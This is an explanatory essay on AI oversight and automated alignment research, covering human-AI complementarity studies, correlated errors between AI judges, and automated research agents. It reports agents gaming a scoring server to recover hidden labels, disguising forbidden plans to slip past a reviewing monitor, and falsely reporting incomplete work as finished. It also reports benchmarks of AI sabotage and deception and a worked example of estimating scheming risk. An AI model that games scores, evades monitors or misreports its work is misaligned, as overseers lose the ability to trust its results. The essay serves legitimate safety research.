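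*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* had ten physicians work on patient cases under the same conditions as an AI agent called MIRA. This is a good way to compare abilities, but doctors in a hospital don't work under those conditions, so it doesn't settle how MIRA would compare with them there.

A trial to settle whether to delegate to the AI would enroll every patient who arrives, including the many with nothing seriously wrong, and randomly assign each to one of three groups. In the first, doctors would work with their usual references, colleagues and specialists. In the second, similar doctors would also have the AI. In the third, the AI would diagnose patients and plan their care, staff would examine them and run tests, and a doctor could step in only under rules set in advance. The researchers would follow all the patients for some months and record missed diseases,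 needless procedures, deaths, costs and waiting times.

Such a trial would have to be large, because serious mistakes are rare. If doctors miss a serious disease in 2% of patients and AI would miss it in 1.5%, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives roughly 10,800, or more than 32,000 for three groups. MASAI shows that trials of this size are possible.

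A trial could use fewer patients by randomising only the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree, because the choice between them matters only in those cases. Both would assess every patient separately, and each disagreement would be randomly assigned to the doctor's plan or the AI's. Suppose they disagree about a fifth of patients, and the whole half-point difference arises there, with misses of 5% under the doctor's plan and 2.5% under the AI's. The trial would then need about 900 disagreements in each group, so it would have to assess about 9,000 patients, compared with 21,600 for a two-group trial.

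An ethics committee would rightly object if either the doctor or the system suspected a heart attack and a coin toss sent the patient home. Trial staff would have to act on every such alarm and randomise only where both plans were defensible. The trial would therefore provide the least evidence about the most dangerous disagreements. Doctors could still learn something from those cases, because acting on every alarm would show which ones were real.

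## Do models that outscore people make better overseers?

A hospital can follow its patients and find out whether the doctor or the AI system was right, but a mistake that an AI overseer misses may never be discovered. Researchers therefore test overseers on cases whose answers they already know. Models outscore ordinary people on most of these tests, but an average score doesn't show how often an overseer will catch the particular mistakes of the model it oversees.

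### A small model against 420 people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI could judge better together than either could alone, which is known as complementarity. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing benchmarks of specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The human answers came from 420 online workers with experience evaluating AI models, who earned £15 an hour. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

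The model got 98.3% on one benchmark of simple facts, so the researchers excluded it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and the other 952 to measure the results. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these 952 questions, and the majority of the people were right on 49.9%. Individual people averaged 43.5%.

Three of the benchmarks tested oversight directly. People and the model read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

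| Test | What the assistant does in the deceptive transcripts | Transcripts | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Steers a user towards a secret goal, such as clicking a suspicious link | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Defends false answers to factual questions | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Carries out sabotage while doing the job it was given | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |

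People's lead on Hidden Agenda comes from a single transcript, and individuals averaged only 77.8% there, so the result is best treated as a tie. The model did much better than people on SHADE-Arena, but neither was a useful monitor. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the full set were deceptive, so a person who answered "suspicious" every time would have been right about 67% of the time.

The labels may explain some of these poor scores. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as innocent if the assistant finished its assigned job but not the sabotage, so some "innocent" transcripts may contain a failed attempt at sabotage, which a careful reader would rightly call suspicious. They also removed the assistants' private reasoning because it made deception too easy to spot. A developer's own monitor might be able to read that reasoning.

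### Why combining them added 0.4 points

People and the model sometimes failed on different questions, so a rule that always picked the better answer could have beaten both. Xu and colleagues tried several rules based on confidence. One used the model's answer unless the model's confidence fell below a threshold, in which case it used the people's answer. The best rules scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. That gain is four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from luck.

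The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 78%, roughly nine points more than the model alone. To gain any of those points, a rule had to identify questions on which people would do better, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to them.

One reason is that questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 35.2% of the time. Handing all of those questions to people would have slightly lowered the score.

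On the deception tests, the model's confidence didn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a sample from the whole benchmark, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. On the deception tests, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Adjusting the confidence figures can't fix this, because right and wrong answers received about the same confidence.

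The researchers also tried to help people with the doubtful questions. In one version, they showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The help mostly led them to agree with the model, which is of little use when an overseer's job is to notice the model's mistakes.

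In another version, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. It answered those it was confident about, passed the others to a person and then combined the answers. This raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on a set of questions that required several separate look-ups. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on graduate-level science questions, which require considering many constraints at once, though there were only 12 of them.

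This method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to include that question for each part of the conversation. This would probably help, but a person who sees only a model's questions will still miss anything those questions don't cover.

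The participants were not security specialists, and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than current models. Stronger models should widen the gap on knowledge questions, but a higher score wouldn't show whether their confidence is any more informative about deception.

### How to measure shared mistakes

How much one judge can add to another depends on how often they fail on the same cases. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this, called error consistency, to compare people with networks that recognise images. Two judges agree, in this sense, on a case that both get right or both get wrong. The measure is

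κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what we would see if their mistakes were unrelated. If the judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A κ of 0 means that two decision-makers fail on the same cases as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always do. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with different designs made very similar mistakes, while networks and people made mistakes on the same cases little more often than expected by chance.

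Accuracy alone can't reveal any of this. Suppose two judges each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and each get 90% right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for the share of cases on which both are wrong:

both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which equals κ when the judges are equally accurate. With error rates of 10%, the formula gives:

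| | Unrelated mistakes (κ = 0) | Similar mistakes (κ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 82 |
| Judges disagree | 180 | 36 |
| Share of one judge's 100 errors that the other gets right | 90% | 18% |

Now suppose one judge is a model doing the work and the other is its AI overseer. If their mistakes are similar, the overseer flags 36 answers and catches 18 of the 100 errors. A person who is right only 60% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would catch 60 of them. That person would also flag 360 of the 900 correct answers, so only one in seven of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with half of those the AI overseer flags. A developer who can check flagged answers quickly should prefer the less accurate person. If each check takes a specialist a day, the AI overseer may be the better choice, even though it misses most of the errors.

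Xu and colleagues' totals imply a κ of roughly 0.26 between GPT-5-mini and the people. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the people would have been right on half of the questions the model got wrong. They were right on 29%, partly because some of the benchmarks were hard for both.

A low κ doesn't guarantee that combining two judges' verdicts will help much. On SHADE-Arena, people and the model disagreed about 60% of the transcripts. One of them must be right each time they disagree, so a perfect referee, who always picks the right verdict when there is one, would have scored about 80%. But if one judge called every transcript suspicious and another called none suspicious, the same referee would score 100%, even though neither judge had learned anything from the transcripts.

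Reading the cases gives better evidence that people and models detect different things. In SHADE-Arena, people detected signs of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong sum in an allocation. In Hidden Agenda, people detected an assistant's attempts to get a researcher's email address, and the model detected suspicious links. A developer could send each kind of case to the judge that is better at it. But the pattern is based on few transcripts, and the researchers found it after seeing the answers, so it needs testing on new transcripts.

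### AI judges and the models that resemble them

Shared mistakes are a particular worry when one language model oversees another, because many models learn from similar data by similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced a measure of model similarity related to error consistency. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to each option. The study found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

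Earlier research showed that models tend to favour their own answers. The new result suggests using a different model as the judge doesn't fully remove the bias. A plausible explanation is that a judge is unlikely to mark down a mistake it would have made itself. Similarity also mattered in training, where a strong model learning from a weaker model's answers improved more if the two had different knowledge.

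Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer were more alike, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their developers and designs differed. An overseer from a rival company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

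Faulty answer keys, which cause a growing share of recorded errors as models improve, could account for part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the benchmark will record a shared mistake. But faulty keys can't easily explain why judges favour similar models when they grade written answers, and different names don't make two models independent. A developer can measure the overlap by planting known errors in the first model's work, or collecting real ones that people have confirmed, and counting how many the second model catches. That count can go out of date if the first model learns from the second model's verdicts, as the Go attackers learned from a fixed opponent.

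### Knowing when not to answer

An overseer that is unsure can pass the case to someone else, but only if it recognises that it is unsure. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and a blank the same score of zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a benchmarking firm, separates the two. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

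wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer.

In autumn 2026, hallucination rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless answered a larger share of questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

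The rate needs some care, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to get wrong, and one that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. Counting all the answers avoids this. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, from which we can work out roughly what two models did with every 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
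|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 590 | 45 | 365 |

Fable 5.1 knew more, but when it gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon. If people could settle every question that the models left open, Carbon's users would end up with about a fifth as many errors, but they would have more than three times as many questions to settle. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone with no one to ask, if a wrong answer did no more harm than a blank. For an overseer, a wrong answer can be much worse than a blank, because the developer may conclude from it that nobody else needs to look.

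These figures concern factual questions. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on questions of law may still be overconfident when an agent has deceived it. GPT-5-mini's confidence was useful on ordinary questions but not on deception, so developers have to test calibration on the kind of case the overseer will judge.

### Keeping the judgments apart

People who see a model's answer often adopt its mistakes. One remedy is to hide the answer from them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, the decision goes to a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer.

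The researchers used more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They calculated what the procedure would have produced and compared it with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Nobody ran it live, and real tiebreakers might judge a case differently if they knew it was disputed.

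The tree's advantage came from how the two methods settled disagreements between a person and the AI. When the AI was right, people with advice changed their answer only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person, who judged independently, sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with advice did better, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The result could reverse with a less accurate AI or on cases chosen to fool it.

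People in these experiments gave advice too little weight, whereas people in the GPT-5-mini study trusted it too much. Timing may explain the difference, because many of the people in Berger's data had already reached their own answer when the advice arrived, while those in the GPT-5-mini study saw the model's suggestions first.

If all the mistakes are unrelated, and each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the tree is right with probability

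h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree gives the right answer 93% of the time. If each person is right only 60% of the time, that falls to 79%, and the AI would do better alone.

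The formula predicts about 89% on Hidden Agenda when applied to the individual scores in the GPT-5-mini study, which is better than either people or the model did. On SHADE-Arena it predicts 48%, ten points below the model, because the people there were worse than chance. Even the 89% is probably too high, since people also share mistakes with each other. On Web of Lies, a majority vote of three people did no better than one person, although it would have raised the score from 73% to 82% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

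The tree also takes a lot of human work. Every case needs at least one person, and between 22% and 49% of the cases in these data needed two. A laboratory could use it to decide whether to release a model or to check a random sample of an AI grader's verdicts, but not to check millions of answers a week.

### What a team can't do

People can't improve on an AI overseer, however the two are combined, if they have nothing to add. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a proof by Donahue and colleagues about people and algorithms whose error rates vary between kinds of case. In their model, a team can't beat its better member if one partner does at least as well as the other on every kind. A developer who wants people to improve on an AI overseer should therefore look for kinds of case where people do better. The emails in Hidden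 Agenda may be an example.

Guo and colleagues propose a stricter limit. They argue that once the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's passes a certain threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, they put the threshold at 0.8. But their formula gives 3.2, and a correlation can't exceed 1. They also say the formula is exact only for judges who do little better than chance.

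The two similar judges in the example above also count against a sharp threshold. They disagree on 36 questions out of 1,000, and a rule that picks the right answer in more than half of those will score above 90%, however strongly their errors correlate overall. Correlation shrinks the possible gain but eliminates it only when the judges never disagree or nothing indicates which of them is right.

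The paper's data support that weaker conclusion. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program, combining the answers added 4.2 points on average when the correlation was below the threshold, and 0.3 points, which could be chance, when it was above. The gain also rose from 2.1 to 5.8 points as the partners differed more in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. A less accurate partner can therefore still help if their confidence is low when they are wrong.

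These limits apply to choosing between existing answers. People who talk a problem through can reach an answer neither of them had at the start, as the quiz teams did when they outscored someone who always knew which agent to believe.

### Testing the team instead of the model

If an overseer's value depends on who works with it, developers should test them together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want this to become normal practice. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that benchmarks which pit AI against people neglect skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty, and push developers to build replacements for human workers. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI didn't make the best partner, because people couldn't predict when it would fail.

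The proposal has three levels of testing. Developers would still test every model alone, since that takes few resources and shows what the model can do. They would then test promising designs with simulated people, and systems close to release with real people. Tests for dangerous capabilities already take this approach when they measure how much a model helps a person do harm.

The authors' main answer to the obvious objection, cost, is to use simulated people. They concede that the simulations underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. The trial of medical chatbots described earlier gives a stronger reason for caution, because its simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. A simulated overseer built from a language model might also share the blind spots of the model under test and so miss the failures that a human overseer is there to catch.

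The argument about jobs depends on what sort of economy people want, and a developer could reject it and still need team tests for oversight. But a good team score doesn't show that the people contributed anything. In the GPT-5-mini study, the combined system scored 69.3% and the people scored 49.9%, yet between 93% and 99% of the combined system's answers came straight from the model. A developer who published only the team's score could claim human oversight even if the people changed almost nothing. A useful report would also give the model's score on its own, the number of its mistakes the people caught, and the number of its correct answers they overturned.

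## Can models be trusted with research that nobody can check?

Developers can measure how well an overseer catches mistakes when they already know where the mistakes are. But they also want models to take over research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and in much of that research nobody knows the right answer in advance. So far, models have done best on problems where a computer can score every attempt.

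### Nine agents and one score

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the strong student learns from the labels. The hope is that the student will end up better than its teacher. Researchers measure this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

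PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

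The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. They could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. They also worked for 800 hours, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score, which is less than 0.7. The simple human decision to spread out the work therefore seems to account for more than a quarter of the gap.

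### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents could submit answers to a scoring server without limit, and some used it to find the correct labels. For each of the five examples they were least sure of, they changed the answer and resubmitted, and if the score rose, the new answer was right. Other agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the result that happened to score best and used it to train the next model.

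On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs against tests of their own. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

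Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, so outright cheating doesn't explain the 0.97. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents use the final test for practice. The agents kept whichever methods scored well on it, and some will have scored well by luck.

Testing the methods on new problems gives a better idea of their value. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice what people had managed. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method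 corrects doubtful labels using the strong model's own leanings, which were too weak to help on Anthropic's data. The researchers suspect they drew those leanings out badly, so this failure doesn't settle whether the method could work.

Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Anyone who doubts a method can test it on new data, as the researchers did, and see whether it still scores as well.

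### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

A follow-up in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used harder tests and got stronger results. Teams of five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small, publicly available models. These included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and complying with disguised harmful requests. To try each method, the agents could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

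Each method's score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that it covered, averaged over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to help on even one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods covered 26% of the distance for agreeing with users' mistakes, 82% for deception, and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

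This time the agents never saw the test questions. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved behaviour on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The check for side effects was weaker, because it could miss a fall of about 11 points in general ability. The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

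For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while a team of agents typically tried about 150 methods. Making more attempts also raises the best score through luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and the result mostly shows the value of quick feedback.

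Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether people's ideas help. They started 30 runs from the researchers' proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need an expert to choose their starting point on this kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through the company's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well it aligned the model.

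A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it would also have failed to notice in its own work.

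### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers often say that models lack "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests the last two abilities on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words and a separate model coded and ran it, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison.

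The human side was unusually strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 specialists, at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant research first. The specialists had the same coding model and the same 40 hours on one chip. The measure was

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task, so the model beat the best of a few specialists in each field. With only eight tasks the estimate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

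Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. This may do little harm when a reliable score soon exposes a false lead, but in research without such a score, the next project could be based on that lead.

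Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an older model, and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. Neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so they might have slowed down just as much.

None of these experiments required a model to decide which problem deserved attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. It tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the models' choices were compared with the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most other models did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

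With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from a coin toss. The answer key is also less reliable than 77% suggests. Researchers' first opinions agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose after they discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues dropped the doubtful cases. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. The person who replied agreed, but thought it fairer to give models more time to reason. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points when it disagreed with them.

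The four studies therefore tested different judgments:

| Study | What it scored | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Finding methods that raise a given score | Choosing the problem and the score |
| Chen and colleagues | Finding training that reduces known misbehaviour | Noticing misbehaviour that has no benchmark |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designing and interpreting experiments on a set problem | Choosing the problem |
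| Baig and colleagues | Picking the proposal that researchers prefer | Whether the proposal would have worked |

### Mistakes that reviewers can't see

The judgments in the right-hand column are hard to test because people are unreliable judges of the answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write exact rules for recognising one. A task becomes hard to supervise when people's judgment of the results is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers then helps little, because they tend to make the same mistake.

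One such task is deciding what a safety test means. Developers can't give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Chen and colleagues argue that their research is comparatively safe to automate because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to tell whether each fix works. But people chose the benchmarks, and somebody still has to judge whether a model that does better on them would deceive its users less.

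Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks a new model is as likely as not to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. Ten studies look for signs of scheming. Each is certain to find nothing if the model is innocent and has a 50% chance of finding nothing if it is scheming. All ten find nothing. Since the developer began with even odds, the chance that the model is scheming is now

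S / (S + 1)

where S is the chance that all ten studies would miss a scheming model. If the studies are independent, S is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.001, and the developer can put the risk at 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, none of the studies could have found anything. This possibility raises S to slightly more than 0.1 and the risk to about 9%, some ninety times what it was before. Each study on its own is almost as good as before, since it would miss a scheming model 55% of the time instead of 50%. A reviewer who read the ten papers one by one could therefore approve them all and still dangerously underestimate the overall risk.

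These mistakes don't require sabotage, and human researchers can make them too. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems' mistakes may be harder to catch. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones that people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. And copies of one model share their training, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate researchers.

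Science usually recovers from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a developer who wrongly believes that a system is safe will release it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a way automated research could fail, which means that a large number of favourable papers from AI agents could be much weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers don't estimate how likely this failure is, and their argument doesn't show that a developer would be safer relying on human research alone, since people also misjudge evidence and produce much less of it.

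### Checking the work or checking the worker

People often trust work they can't check because they know something about where it came from. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask about its authors' reputations and who reviewed it. A detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi has evaluated both the alibi and its source, because the details count only if the suspect couldn't have made them up, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence.

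Developers can evaluate the process behind an AI system's research by studying how the system behaves on work they can check and using this to predict how it will behave on work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3. Tools that reveal a model's internal reasoning could add to this evidence.

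Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or mathematical proof. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where the only way to evaluate an idea is to think and argue about it. Philosophers and forecasters have long worked this way, and they still disagree about a great deal. Alignment researchers do conceptual research when they choose a strategy or decide whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe.

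His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could keep some recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields arrive at the same results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. The studies by Wen's and Chen's teams suggest that the first part of the plan is already under way, at least for problems where results can be scored.

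Bowkis and colleagues object that this kind of plan can't confirm that a model's good work carries over to tasks people can't check, because someone would have to check those tasks. Success at level 2 is evidence about level 3, but performance at level 3 still has to be predicted, and KataGo's trouble with loops shows that a skill can fail abruptly on cases that look only slightly different. Carlsmith's method makes the prediction safer if the steps are small. His goal is also more modest than trusting a superhuman system, since he wants AI researchers as good as the best human ones and would let people keep reviewing their work and step in when they find a problem.

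### What handing over would require

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. They expect that developers may have to hand over this work in a hurry because people will be too slow to keep up. They would much prefer more time and say that a rushed handover "poses huge risks".

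First, the systems must not be scheming. They must also accept correction and shutdown through an official process and leave long-term decisions about how to govern the world to people. They also need sound judgment on confusing questions where they will get little feedback, and they have to keep it through the equivalent of years of work by thousands of copies. In the formal theory of deference, whether to defer to a system likewise depends on its values and the options open to it, as well as its accuracy.

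Greenblatt and Stastny think the first systems can be imperfect, as long as they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, which will then improve the next generation. They call this the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but admit that nobody really knows how good the first systems must be. They suggest the judgment of top human safety experts as a reasonable target. They put the chance of success after a good start at perhaps more than 90%, even with only a month or so to spare. This figure is a guess, and most of the difficulty is in getting a good start.

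They also recommend handing over to systems that are barely capable enough for the job. More capable systems would work faster, but people would find it harder to supervise them and to detect scheming. This advice goes against choosing the model with the highest score. Once several models can do the research, a developer who followed it might prefer the weakest.

A developer could also let AI systems settle some questions while people keep control of the rest. If the systems did good research but had poor strategic judgment, for example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems improved. Partial delegation is much easier to defend than full deference, because each task needs its own evidence and a failure in one need not affect the others. The argument for full deference rests on Greenblatt and Stastny's expectation that human work will become too slow to matter.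 It is much weaker if they are wrong, or if governments and companies agree to slow down.

### Having an ability and using it

Even a model with all the abilities this research requires might not use them. The last of the four steps from a score to delegation is concluding that the model will use its abilities, and tests of ability provide little evidence about this. A model can fail even on an ordinary case by doing careless work and presenting it as finished.

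In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from 2026, Greenblatt describes this from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often skipped the hard parts, stopped early and reported that they had finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment, it often left out substantial parts without saying so in its report. Yet when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. The model could evidently recognise that the work was incomplete, so greater ability wouldn't necessarily have helped.

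Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it arose because graders in training rewarded work that looked good, which is easier to produce than good work when a task is hard to check. He doesn't think the models are plotting anything. If his explanation is right, the problem will be worst in the research that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

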